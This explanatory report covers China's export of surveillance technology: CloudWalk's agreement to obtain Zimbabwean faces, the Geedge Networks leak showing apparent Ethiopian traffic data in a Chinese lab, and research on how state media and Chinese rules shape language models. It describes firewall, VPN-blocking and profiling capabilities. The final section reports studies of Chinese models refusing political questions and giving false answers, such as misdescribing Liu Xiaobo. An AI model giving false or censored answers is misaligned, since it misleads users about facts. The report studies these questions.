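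All this is indirect evidence about embedded values. Police data helped Chinese companies build software that recognises faces in video, and researchers everywhere have made detecting people one of the field's main tasks. Buyers abroad receive the results, including software that is good at following people and has "person" as a ready-made category. It is unclear how much of this is due to police demand, because commercial customers pay for many of the same abilities.

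Fixed lists of labels may matter less in future. According to the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, older video analysis could detect only the narrow set of objects that developers had, with much effort, trained it to find. Newer models that combine vision and language can also interpret written requests, so an operator could describe the person or behaviour to look for even if no developer had created a category for it. Developers would then influence the system more through what the model learned from its training data and which requests it refused than through a list of labels.

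## Zimbabwe's agreement to share faces with CloudWalk

In 2018 Zimbabwe agreed to give CloudWalk, a Chinese face-recognition company, pictures of its people's faces so that the company could train its software on them. This is a rare case in which the original deal included sending data back to the exporter. There is good evidence that both sides intended the transfer, but no public proof that it took place.

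### What each side promised

Zimbabwean officials attended the signing at CloudWalk's headquarters in Guangzhou on 26 March 2018, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Academy of Science CloudWalk to export AI technology to Zimbabwe*. CloudWalk was then three years old. Yao Zhiqiang, one of its research directors, said the company was "lucky" to get the order, which came on the Guangzhou government's recommendation (Identity Week, *Chinese facial ID firm targets Africa*). The city also gave CloudWalk a grant for the project (Jili 2022, *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa*).

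CloudWalk named its system "Eagle Eye". It included a face-recognition engine, a data analysis platform, infrared cameras and face-scanning stations, according to RADII's *China Exports Facial Scan Tech to Zimbabwe*. The company was to provide security at airports, railway stations and bus stations, supply face recognition for financial services and help set up a national face database (Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project*). Christopher Mutsvangwa, an adviser to President Mnangagwa, looked forward to Zimbabweans paying for groceries by scanning their faces.

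This was a framework agreement, which sets out what the parties intend and usually leaves prices, quantities and dates to later contracts. Two months after the signing, MISA Zimbabwe's *Digest* (2018) called the details of Mnangagwa's agreements with China "sketchy" and relied on *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, for its information about this one.

CCAS's *China- Security companies ingress Africa* says that Zimbabwe "will send data on millions of black faces" to help train the technology, and that CloudWalk declined to disclose the deal's value. According to the blog Prophecy Update (2025), the US Treasury later said the agreement required Zimbabwe to send images from the surveillance network to CloudWalk's offices in China. Yao instead spoke of a database that Zimbabwe's government would provide.

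Like police video in China, street footage is useful for training because it shows the same people many times, but it has no names attached. An identity register has the names but may hold only one posed photograph per person. A company with both could use the register to label the footage, which would make the two together much more useful than either alone.

CloudWalk was open about wanting its software to work better on darker skin. An employee, Zhou Yuye, told *Global Times* in April 2018 that the company was "recalibrating the system for darker skin metrics". Quartz's *China is exporting facial recognition software to Africa, expanding its vast database* reports that CloudWalk had already done this with three-dimensional light technology and was also working on different hairstyles and body shapes. Yao said extending the software's abilities would require enough data. According to Gwagwa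 and Garbe's *Exporting Repression*, Beijing presented the exchange as "win-win" diplomacy.

### From "will send" to "sends"

The best evidence on the transfer is Yao's interview with *Global Times* in May 2018, about two months after the signing. According to Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages*, he said CloudWalk was waiting for the Zimbabwean government's database of pictures and was training its AI on data it had collected itself. The project still needed cameras and a network, and the coming election had affected its progress.

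The government seems to have had second thoughts soon afterwards. In *Digital ID in Zimbabwe*, a case study for the research organisation The Engine Room, Baker writes that officials realised what the data was worth to China and demanded a better deal, which led Hikvision to make an offer. A consultant involved in the negotiations said, "We were just giving away our data". For this, Baker cites a Bloomberg article, Prasso's *China's Digital Silk Road Is Looking More Like an Iron Curtain* (2019). Hikvision signed its own agreement for a national face-recognition system in June 2018, so any rethink probably began within three months of the CloudWalk signing.

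The Zimbabwe Independent's *Surveillance to consolidate political power*, an extract from a report for a German political foundation, says the CloudWalk agreement reportedly stalled when Zimbabwe asked for a discount. It gives no source for this, and both accounts may come from the same negotiators. If they are right, the transfer may never have begun, or may have gone ahead later on better terms.

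Several publications nevertheless turned the plan into a completed or continuing transfer:

- Dzoma, in *Zimbabwe Government Is Sending Our Faces To China*, used the present tense in the headline, but the article itself says that the deal "will see" Zimbabwe sending the data.
- Mind Matters (2020) wrote that Zimbabwe "sends images of its citizens", and then quoted an article in *The Atlantic* that says only that the terms require it to.
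- Biometric Update's *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean’s face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking* contradicts its own headline in the first sentence, where CloudWalk is only "getting nearer" to a database of registered voters. The article, from around the 2022 by-elections, also says the project will "soon reach" the building of cameras and networks, which is almost what Yao said in 2018.

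*Algorithmic Coloniality* (Travers, 2024) says in its abstract that opaque agreements between Chinese companies and the Zimbabwean government led to "the illicit transfer and misuse of citizen data". The study draws on documents, press reports, and interviews and surveys with ten Zimbabwean professionals, including lawyers, researchers and engineers. People in those jobs can describe the secrecy around the deals well, but they would not normally see what data leaves government servers.

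The only available figure, "millions" of faces, comes from accounts of what Zimbabwe would send. Only a server log or training record could give an actual count, since better accuracy on African faces could also come from pictures CloudWalk had gathered itself. An outside audit could provide that count. In Kenya, the French company OT-Morpho agreed to an audit of its election system after the opposition complained, but Gwagwa and Garbe expect it would be harder to get CloudWalk to be open about how it stores and uses Zimbabweans' faces.

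### The law at the time, and what was built

Zimbabwe had no effective data protection law when it signed the agreement. Baker describes the existing 2002 act as "fairly irrelevant" to the new technology. The Cyber and Data Protection Act followed in December 2021, so any pictures that left the country before then had little legal protection. The new act doesn't explicitly address the risks of AI, according to Msonza (2025) in *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025*. Travers reports that the government completed both the CloudWalk and Hikvision deals without consulting the public or seeking parliament's approval.

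Any consent would have been doubtful, because the state was already collecting biometric data to register voters and issue new identity cards, and people who need a vote or food aid can't easily refuse. Farmworkers told Baker's colleagues that they did not trust the government with their data but handed it over "for survival". Hussein, in *Win-win or win lose* (2022), argues that the deal treats Africans' faces as a commodity, so whether Zimbabweans gain from it depends partly on whether they agreed to the collection.

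Zimbabwe did get some of the equipment. Travers writes that Mutsvangwa confirmed the arrival of CloudWalk's face-recognition sensors in 2018, and cites a Zimbabwean journalist's report that the government was collecting data with donated cameras at airports, border points and state facilities. Later work seems to have relied more on other vendors. Hikvision and Huawei provided cameras for pilot projects in Harare and Bulawayo, and in February 2021 Mnangagwa opened a national data centre that the Chinese company Inspur had helped establish. Huawei disputed 2020 reports that it had received $20 million towards a camera grid.

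CloudWalk is less likely to have built the national face database. According to Ngwenya's *Zimbabwe's Big Brother technology is a threat to digital rights*, the cabinet approved hiring a private partner in May 2021 for a national biometric database to produce passports, identity cards and birth certificates. The government would have had less need of a partner if CloudWalk had already built the database, although the unnamed partner could have been CloudWalk itself.

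Reports conflict on how much of the surveillance network works. The March 2026 study of eleven African countries had no figure for Zimbabwe's smart cameras, and Biometric Update's summary of the study doesn't mention CloudWalk. CITE's *Zim’s AI surveillance cameras spark constitutional concerns* reports that cameras that can read faces and number plates are still being installed in Harare, Bulawayo, Mutare and Victoria Falls. Courteney Mukoyi, who heads a Zimbabwean legal foundation, told CITE it was still unclear who would have access to the data and what the government had agreed with its Chinese suppliers.

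### Why African faces were valuable

A facial recognition system trained on few African faces may identify two different Zimbabweans as the same person.

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study, which made the problem famous, tested how accurately software from IBM, Microsoft and China's Megvii classified 1,270 faces as male or female. The faces belonged to lawmakers from three African and three Nordic countries. Error rates were up to 34 percentage points higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The study did not test how well the software identified individuals.

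The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested identification directly in a 2019 report, and Hussein cites its finding that 189 algorithms were least accurate on women of colour. False matches differed between groups much more than missed matches. When comparing pairs of photographs, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. But several Chinese algorithms had low false match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training data matters a great deal. The best software has since become much more accurate, though NIST's later tests still show differences between groups. The 2019 results are probably a better guide than the later ones to what CloudWalk was selling when it signed the agreement.

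CloudWalk could have sold more accurate software across Africa, but there were other possible sources of pictures besides Zimbabwe's government. For example, Google's contractors gave people $5 gift cards to play a "selfie game" that collected images of their faces, according to Hussein.

### A worked example of false alarms

The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose a city's cameras scan 1,000,000 faces a day, and 10 of them belong to people on a watch list. The software detects 90% of those, or 9 people. Its false alarm rate is 0.1%, so the other 999,990 scans produce about 1,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

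$$\frac{9}{9 + 999{,}990 \times 0.001} \approx 0.9\%$$

The software wrongly flags only 0.1% of the people who are not on the list. But those people outnumber the people on the list by about 100,000 to one, so more than 99% of the alarms are wrong.

| False alarm rate | Correct alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | About 10,000 | 0.09% |
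| 0.1% | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | About 100 | 8% |

The first row shows what could happen if the vendor had measured the 0.1% rate on Chinese faces and the software made ten times as many false matches on Zimbabweans. The last row shows the effect of cutting the rate tenfold. Even then, most alarms are wrong, so an officer who treats an alarm as proof of identity will usually stop the wrong person.

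A longer watch list also produces more false alarms, because each passer-by has more chances to resemble someone on it. At the same threshold, going from 1,000 names to 10,000 would produce roughly ten times as many. If a government adds protesters to a list of robbers, people who are neither therefore become more likely to be flagged by mistake.

### Better accuracy and better tracking

Training on local faces is the obvious way to lower the false-alarm rate from the first row of the table to the last. It would spare thousands of people a day from false alarms and make the system far more useful to the police. At a rate of 0.1%, an alarm goes off about every 86 seconds, and officers would soon start to ignore them. At 0.01%, an alarm goes off about every 13 minutes, and a small team could check each one properly. Police would then be much more likely to catch the nine people on the list,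 whether they were armed robbers or journalists.

This is a real concern in Zimbabwe, where there were 49 reported cases of abduction and torture in 2019, according to UN figures that Travers cites. In 2020, after opposition activists said they had been abducted and tortured, the home affairs minister disputed their account using what he claimed was location data from their phones and car. Travers believes the face-recognition network was almost certainly used to target them, but the data the minister presented didn't come from face recognition. The case shows that the government was willing to use location data against its critics. More accurate cameras would give it more such data, so whether Zimbabweans should want CloudWalk to recognise them better depends largely on who is on the watch list and what happens to people the police find.

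### Who sets the threshold

Police can also cut false alarms without new training data by raising the match threshold, but the system then misses more of the people they are looking for. Suppose a higher threshold in the example cuts the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% but lowers detection from 90% to 70%. The city then has about 900 fewer false alarms a day and misses two more people on the list.

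Whether that is a good trade is a value judgement that no accuracy test can settle, even if the person choosing the threshold sees it as a technical setting. If a false alarm means that an officer glances at a second photograph, 900 of them may be acceptable to find two murderers. But if it means a night in a cell, or if the two people are wanted for organising a march, the higher threshold is clearly better.

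The vendor usually sets the default threshold and decides which faces to test it on. The police can then change the threshold, or leave it alone because nobody has explained what it does. A legislature or court could set limits, but according to Msonza, Zimbabwe's data protection act has no explicit rules on auditing algorithms or automated decisions. People whom the system wrongly flags have the most to lose from a low threshold, but they have no say in choosing it and no adequate means of redress.

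A government could measure the system's false alarm rate without sending any faces abroad. It could ask 10,000 local volunteers who are not on the watch list to walk past the cameras. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about ten of them would set off an alarm, which is enough for a rough estimate, and officials could repeat the test at several thresholds. The pictures could stay on a server in Zimbabwe that the vendor could not access. CloudWalk would still need training data to make the software better at telling Zimbabweans apart, but the government would know how many false alarms to expect before deciding whether to provide that data.

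## Geedge Networks and the traffic data of its client states

Geedge Networks is a Chinese company that sells internet monitoring equipment to governments. No public contract obliges its clients to send data to China, but researchers have found what appear to be records of Ethiopian internet traffic in the code repositories of a Chinese state laboratory that works with the company. This is the strongest public evidence so far that data from exported surveillance systems goes back to the exporting country. Zimbabwe, by contrast, agreed to send data to its vendor, but nobody has proved that the data arrived.

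### The company, the laboratory and the leak

Fang Binxing, a computer scientist often called the father of the Great Firewall (China's national system of internet filters), co-founded Geedge in 2018 and is its chief scientist. In January 2024 he said the company aimed to promote Chinese technologies globally, giving priority to countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, according to *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025).

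The MESA (Massive Effective Stream Analysis) lab belongs to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* traces the lab to a national laboratory that Fang set up at the end of 2008. Some of that laboratory's staff formed the MESA team in 2012, and by 2016 the team had contracts worth more than 35 million a year, presumably in yuan. Zheng Chao, a founding member, became Geedge's chief technology officer, and many of the lab's teachers and students appear as contributors in Geedge's code history. Because so many people were involved in both, anyone building the product could probably obtain a dataset the lab had.

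On 11 September 2025 an activist group published 572 GiB of files from Geedge and the lab. About 80% of that is an archive of software packages, and the rest includes internal documents, support tickets and source code. InterSecLab, a digital forensics group, had spent months studying more than 100,000 of the documents with Amnesty International, several newspapers and other organisations. It published its findings, *The Internet Coup*, two days before the release.

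The leaked source code is almost certainly genuine. In *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) built a working copy of Geedge's main product from the code and found quirks that also appear in the live Great Firewall. According to *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* (Cimpanu, 2026), the quirks match one of the three known systems that send false answers to users who look up a blocked site. A forger could hardly have faked that match, though it doesn't authenticate every document in the leak.

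### The gateway, the database and the dashboard

Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, is installed in telecoms operators' data centres. It uses deep packet inspection to monitor and block websites and apps. On mobile networks it can also link a subscriber's activity to a phone mast, which gives their rough location in real time.

A database called TSG Galaxy stores records of the traffic. Officials search them through a dashboard called Cyber Narrator, where they can look up the users of a particular service and then issue new rules for blocking or monitoring. They can also maintain their own blocklists, while Geedge controls the underlying inspection software and updates it from China.

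OSnews' *China is selling its Great Firewall censorship tools to countries* quotes InterSecLab's list of capabilities, which includes "assigning individual internet users reputation scores based on their online activities". This is closer to an exported scoring system than anything in Venezuela's homeland card. But the score covers only online activity, and the list isn't evidence that any client has used the score to reward or punish anyone.

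### Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Pakistan

Kazakhstan was Geedge's first foreign government client. Between 2019 and 2020 the Taiwanese company ADLINK supplied Geedge with 1,708 network devices for use there, as Hioe (2026) reports from a later InterSecLab investigation.

Geedge began work in Ethiopia around 2021, after war broke out in Tigray. According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), InterSecLab and its partners found that the authorities used Geedge's system to detect and respond to social unrest. The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025) reports that the leaked files also link Geedge to Safaricom's Ethiopian network.

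Lantern's AI-generated index to the leak (2026) lists eleven Ethiopian sites, two of them Safaricom's, which together logged 728,000 connection records a second in March 2024 and 1,383,000 in July. The increase could reflect expanded government monitoring or greater internet use. Because an AI model extracted these figures, they need checking against the original documents.

In Pakistan, Geedge replaced the Canadian company Sandvine, which pulled out in 2023. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) describes the result as a new version of the national firewall that can block any website the authorities consider unlawful, as well as the virtual private networks (VPNs) people use to get around such blocks. According to Global Voices, Geedge built on the equipment Sandvine left behind.

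The dates for Ethiopia and Pakistan are approximate. An internal company timeline in Lantern's index lists Geedge's project wins in a "South Asian country" in May 2021 and an "East Africa country" in May 2022. If these are Pakistan and Ethiopia, the company won the Pakistani work two years before it replaced Sandvine, and was already working in Ethiopia before it formally won the contract. InterSecLab found a fifth foreign client but could not identify it.

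### Myanmar's national firewall

Myanmar is the best-documented case. Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025) uses the leaked files to trace Geedge's work there after the military seized power in February 2021. Geedge ran a pilot from June to November 2022, during which its technicians visited the state telecoms company, trained officials and demonstrated how to block VPNs. A draft contract followed in March 2023. The junta's cyber security centre bought software licences in April 2024, and at the end of May users across the country found their VPNs blocked.

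By then Geedge's equipment was in 26 data centres belonging to 13 operators, with two command centres in Yangon and the capital, Naypyidaw. According to the leaked files, the system was monitoring 81 million connections at once. Myanmar has about 33.4 million internet users, and one phone can keep several connections open, so that figure is consistent with monitoring much of the country's traffic.

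Geedge also gave the junta a list of 55 apps to block first, including VPNs and the messaging app Signal. Global Voices reports that the company helped block all 55. The list shows only what the two sides planned, but the nationwide VPN blocking from May 2024 suggests they carried out at least part of it.

The system is harder to connect to arrests. Justice For Myanmar, a covert activist group, argues that the system helps the junta find and kill its opponents, and cites nearly 1,500 arrests for online posts since 2022. But that count dates from February 2024, three months before the nationwide blocking began, and the posts were on social media, where anyone could have reported them. Tong and Cai found no direct evidence that the junta had used Geedge's technology to target activists, journalists or dissidents, although the junta clearly could.

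### Remote access and the students at the lab

InterSecLab found that Geedge's employees in China manage clients' systems remotely. According to Global Voices, it also found that data on the clients' internet users went to students at the MESA lab.

The second finding matters much more for later AI, because a student who receives a dataset can use it for months and build software with it, while an engineer who logs in to fix a fault may see people's records without keeping a copy.

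Remote access may differ between countries. Justice For Myanmar infers from the network diagrams that the links between the Myanmar data centres and the command centres are probably cut off from the internet. If so, staff in China couldn't log in to that part of the system remotely. They could still get data from it, because the deal included three years of monthly updates and visits by technicians, who could carry files home. Geedge's leaked files also include a recording of traffic from a 2024 test on the network of Campana, a Myanmar operator, though it may contain only the testers' own browsing.

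Benson and Goldstein (2026), who studied the same leak at Vanderbilt University, warn in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that Chinese-built equipment could give China backdoor access to data collected abroad, but write that the Geedge documents do not show this happening. Their account is compatible with InterSecLab's if "backdoor" means access that the client doesn't know about, since a ministry that sends its vendor traffic samples with a support request is knowingly sharing the data. That distinction matters much more to the ministry than to the people whose traffic is in the sample.

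### Sorting 6.9 million domains

*Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) provides a separate check on whether foreign data reached the lab, although the study's main aim was to learn which websites interest a censorship company. The researchers used a program to extract text from the leaked files, including images, archives, recorded traffic and old versions of code, and to pick out everything that looked like a domain name, such as "example.com". It found 14,365,453 candidates, but many were file names. The researchers looked up each candidate from an uncensored network and kept the 6,915,266 that existed.

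They then tested every domain 25 times from each of several places in China, Myanmar, Pakistan and Algeria to see whether it was blocked. They did the same with two standard lists that researchers use to study censorship. Tranco ranks the million most popular domains, and the Canadian research group Citizen Lab lists sites that governments are likely to censor. Of the leaked domains that were blocked somewhere, 298,955 (93.7%) were on neither list.

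This number is useful to people who measure censorship, but it is less striking than it looks because the leaked list is almost seven times as long as Tranco. Even a random list of that length would contain many blocked sites that Tranco lacks. The table compares the share of each list that was blocked.

| Country | Leaked domains blocked | Share of leaked list | Share of Tranco list |
|---|---|---|---|
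| China | 218,339 | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Pakistan | 113,796 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Myanmar | 3,131 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Algeria | 299 | 0.004% | 0.009% |

Outside China, a domain from the leak was less likely to be blocked than one from a list of popular websites, so the 6.9 million domains are not a list of what Geedge's clients censor. The paper's introduction calls them "actual commercial censorship targets", but its results section describes them more cautiously as domains "of interest" to the company or its customers. Sheffey and colleagues say that customers' own rule lists are rare in the leak because they are sensitive.

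### The files labelled E21

The researchers then traced the blocked domains to the files that contained them and found the evidence that data had been sent back. The two files with the most domains blocked in the tests, 57,362 and 36,467, were in the MESA lab's code repositories, and both had names beginning with "E21", Geedge's code for Ethiopia. A similar file, with 13,604 blocked domains, had a label that probably stands for Xinjiang.

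All three file names also contain "SNI", the technical term for the website name that a browser normally sends unencrypted when it opens a secure connection. Equipment on the network can collect these names without breaking encryption. The Ethiopian file names include "Top200w" and "Top120W". In Chinese shorthand "w" means ten thousand, so these are probably lists of the 2 million and 1.2 million most common names. Sheffey and colleagues concluded that the lists appeared to come from network taps rather than published popularity rankings.

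The lists' Ethiopian origin is an inference, because nobody has found a record of their collection. The researchers also couldn't run tests inside Ethiopia, so the domains they counted as blocked were blocked in other countries, and perhaps not in Ethiopia. One way to check the origin would be to compare the lists with independent data on Ethiopian browsing. If local banks, universities and Amharic-language news sites ranked far higher in them than they do worldwide, it would be hard to explain the lists any other way.

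The check is also not fully independent, because Sheffey and colleagues used the same leak as InterSecLab and took the meaning of "E21" from its report. Lantern's index supports that reading, since it describes a traffic report for E21 in which network points are named after the Ethiopian cities of Bahir Dar and Dire Dawa.

The lists name websites, not people, so they are far less intrusive than anyone's browsing history. They are also much easier to copy, because a ranked list of two million names fits on a laptop. At the July 2024 rate in Lantern's index, the Ethiopian sites would produce about 119 billion records a day, and sending all of them to China would be difficult.

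### From research data to a better product

The Ethiopian lists are strong evidence that data left the country. Together with InterSecLab's finding about the students, they show that the lab had foreign data for research.

The folder names give some clues about whether the data made a later product better. The two large Ethiopian lists were in a folder named "galaxy", like Geedge's database, and a third file labelled E21 was in a test folder for the gateway's rules. Developers may therefore have used Ethiopian data to check that their software worked. That would help them find bugs, but it wouldn't mean they had trained a model on the data.

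Stronger evidence would be a record of the same software before and after it learned from the Ethiopian data. Suppose a program that sorts websites into categories got 20% of Ethiopian sites wrong in one version and 12% in the next, with no change in its errors on Kazakh sites. If the developers had added the Ethiopian lists between the two versions, the lists would be the most likely reason for the improvement. The leaked code includes a history of changes, so researchers might still find such a record. Soon after the leak, Wu wrote that nobody had carefully analysed the source code. Ablove and colleagues have since examined the gateway, but they focused on how it works and where similar systems are used.

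One Geedge product does seem to improve with foreign data. The company keeps a shared database of the internet addresses of VPNs and similar services. Tong and Cai, citing InterSecLab, say it compiles this database from all its deployments. When one client's system identifies an address, the others can block it almost immediately, so a user in Pakistan could lose a connection because the authorities in Ethiopia had detected the address. But the database is a list of addresses that needs constant updating, and it doesn't give the software any new ability to recognise things by itself.

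### Language models for profiling

Geedge's researchers also explored whether language models could interpret intercepted data. Benson and Goldstein describe minutes and progress reports about combining location histories, social ties and browsing records into profiles of people the company deemed "harmful". The profiles were meant to predict what these people might do next and with whom. It is unclear how well this worked, and Benson and Goldstein don't report that any of the data came from abroad. If it did, this would be a much more serious use of foreign traffic than a list of websites.

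In 2024 the researchers reported "GPU limitations", a shortage of the chips that run large AI models. They turned towards knowledge graphs, an older method that stores facts about people and their connections explicitly, while looking for ways to get more from the Nvidia chips they had. Benson and Goldstein conclude that American limits on chip exports slowed the work. The timing is consistent with this, since the United States tightened those limits in October 2023. But demand for chips was also surging in China at the time, and a small company might have run short even without the limits.

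### Features tested in Xinjiang

Data collected abroad can be sent to China, and new features developed in China can be supplied to clients abroad. In 2022 Geedge, the MESA lab and the Chinese Academy of Sciences began a project in Xinjiang. According to Global Voices, they tested a version of Cyber Narrator that maps a person's relationships from their contacts, online groups, apps and websites. The software can also detect unusual gatherings and alert officials when a chosen person enters a certain area, changes SIM card or makes an international call.

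Tong and Cai write that foreign clients can "inherit" features first tested in China through software updates. Myanmar's contract provided for monthly updates, and Ablove and colleagues confirm that Geedge's gateway has a lot in common with part of the Great Firewall. Features clearly have a route to foreign clients, but no one has traced a particular feature from Xinjiang to one of them. Myanmar bought Cyber Narrator, but the sales documents describe its purpose there as finding the addresses of services that get around blocking. They don't mention relationship maps or alerts about gatherings. A list of the functions switched on in Naypyidaw would show whether the junta has those too.

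Updates could also spread embedded values through ready-made categories. Sheffey and colleagues found a file listing adult websites in a folder of software for deploying the gateway, and 24,219 of the listed domains were blocked in their tests. If Geedge installs this file for its clients, they start with a Chinese company's judgement of what counts as pornography. Officials can change the list, but few will check tens of thousands of entries to see whether it includes, say, a sexual health clinic. Such blocking may also affect the text that people write and that language models later learn from.

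### What the companies say

Geedge did not answer detailed questions from The Globe and Mail, and neither did China's foreign ministry or its internet regulator. Amnesty International approached 20 companies about Pakistan. Only Sandvine's successor and the American company Niagara Networks, whose products Amnesty found in the new firewall, replied to its final letters. The French company Thales told InterSecLab that its licensing software, which Geedge had used, had nothing to do with surveillance.

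In Myanmar the state telecoms company, the military-linked operator Mytel and several smaller ones did not respond to the allegations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The owner of another operator, ATOM, denied conducting unlawful mass surveillance but would neither confirm nor deny that it had such equipment.

Only Frontiir, one of Myanmar's largest internet providers, flatly denied having Geedge hardware on its premises. Justice For Myanmar and InterSecLab believe the denial is false, because the leak includes a diagram of Geedge equipment in Frontiir's Yangon data centre. The diagram could show a plan that nobody carried out, but a July 2024 document lists the installation as complete at the country's internet providers. The development finance institutions of Britain, Norway and Denmark have all invested in Frontiir, and the British and Danish ones said they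 were discussing customers' data security with the company. They could ask Frontiir to let an independent engineer inspect the data centre.

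## How state control of information reaches language models

A government that controls what people read and publish also influences the text that language models learn from. There is good evidence that Chinese state media and China's rules for AI companies affect models' answers. The evidence about models trained on intercepted conversations comes from journalists. Nobody has shown that a filter sold abroad, such as Geedge's, changed a later model.

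### What censorship removes and what remains to copy

Developers train most language models largely on copies of public web pages. Many use Common Crawl, an open archive that has been saving pages for 18 years. When officials delete posts, close newspapers or frighten people into silence, some text never reaches the archive. State outlets publish large numbers of free articles, and other sites repeat their wording. Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) quotes the sociologist Brandon Stewart as saying that the phrasing recirculates "until it looks like part of the broader information environment". A developer who removes the official sites from the training text will therefore still have many of the copies.

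An exported internet filter has a less direct effect. It stops people inside the country from opening a website, but Common Crawl runs its crawler on servers in the United States and can usually still save the pages. The filter changes Common Crawl's archive only if it changes what people write, for example because a blocked news site loses its readers and closes.

### State media in the training text

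*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a May 2026 *Nature* paper by Waight, Yang and colleagues, including Stewart, examines whether such text changes models' answers through six studies, most of them about China. The researchers first searched CulturaX, a large public training dataset, for runs of words that also appeared in text the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

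The matches were about 41 times as common as matches with Chinese-language Wikipedia. This ratio is less meaningful than it sounds because state outlets publish far more than Wikipedia's volunteers do, and some developers give Wikipedia extra weight in training.

Companies might have removed the state text before training their commercial models. To check, the researchers gave the models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed 3 to 10% of these phrases correctly, at least as high a rate as for phrases from the general web. This suggests that the models had probably been trained on the state text or copies of it.

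The strongest evidence that training on state media changes a model's answers is an experiment with Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Researchers continued its training on state media articles and compared its answers with those of the original. After as few as 6,400 articles, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer to questions in Chinese nearly 80% of the time. In one example from *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' own account in Good Authority, the original model called China "an autocratic country", while the retrained one answered that China was a democracy.

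The effect is probably smaller in ordinary training. The researchers acknowledge that models respond more to the documents they learn from last. A commercial developer would also mix those 6,400 articles with many millions of others. The experiment shows that state text can change a model's answers, but not how much it has changed ChatGPT's or Claude's.

The evidence for commercial models comes from comparing their answers in different languages. In a blind test, nine people compared answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions, and rated the answer to the Chinese-language prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries, models also gave answers more favourable to those in power when asked in the local language, and the difference was larger where the press was less free. The researchers later repeated this test with GPT-5.5 for 38 countries and found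 the same pattern.

A link across countries can have other causes. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models' answers about the war in Ukraine also varied by language, in a pattern resembling public opinion and UN votes. Some of the difference may therefore reflect what speakers of each language believe, though state media influence those beliefs too. The Chinese case is more persuasive because the researchers found the text in a training dataset, found signs of it in commercial models and showed by experiment that it can change a model's answers.

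### Languages with little other text

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured state media in FineWeb, a cleaned version of Common Crawl that developers use for training. It counted pages from the websites of state-owned and public broadcasters, newspapers and news agencies, and used an existing database to separate editorially independent outlets such as the BBC from controlled ones. In English, independent and controlled outlets together made up 0.2 to 0.6% of pages. The shares were much higher in languages with less text online.

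| Language | State media as a share of all pages | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Amharic | 6.5% | 43.7% |
| Kazakh | 5.3% | 68.0% |

Media counted as "controlled" can be controlled by a government other than that of the country where the language is spoken. The database reclassified the US government's international broadcasters as controlled in 2025, so the Uyghur figure may include Radio Free Asia, which is highly critical of Beijing.

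For Chinese, the share was 0.2%, about an eighth of what Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The datasets differ, but one would expect a lower share here if most state text reaches the archive through copies on other websites.

Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The last part of that increase came mainly from independent outlets blocking the software that collects pages for AI training, which most controlled outlets did not block. A public broadcaster that blocks this software to protect its journalism can therefore increase the proportion of propaganda in training data, even though nobody has censored the broadcaster.

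State media can also affect a model after training, because many models now search for documents before they answer. Li and colleagues tested this with questions about 251 disputed territories. Giving models state media articles made their answers less accurate in 8 of 16 set-ups and more accurate in 2. Wikipedia articles improved accuracy in 7 of 8. The researchers used older models such as GPT-4o, so newer ones may handle conflicting sources better.

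Developers can try to correct for censorship. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian text on topics such as the invasion of Ukraine and gay rights, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses the opposing view. Filtering reduces the propaganda but can't supply the articles that Russians were afraid to write.

### China's rules for AI companies

Chinese developers also restrict their models deliberately, because the law requires it. Rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to generate content that damages the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a service.

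China issued detailed requirements in February 2024. According to *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025), a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Developers must reject a source of training text if more than 5% of it is "illegal or harmful", and they can't use information that China blocks, which includes Wikipedia. The ban on blocked information is the most direct link between a national internet filter and a model's training data, but it comes from Chinese law, and no filter exported by Geedge or anyone else includes it.

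Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, while the other five refused less than 3% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

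Training text alone is unlikely to explain why the Chinese models refused more often. If it did, they should have been much more willing to answer in English, but language made less difference than where the developer was based. The gap also shrank on less sensitive questions. The model with the fewest refusals predated the 2023 rules, but it also came from a university project, so the rules may not be the reason. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove the rules caused the refusals.

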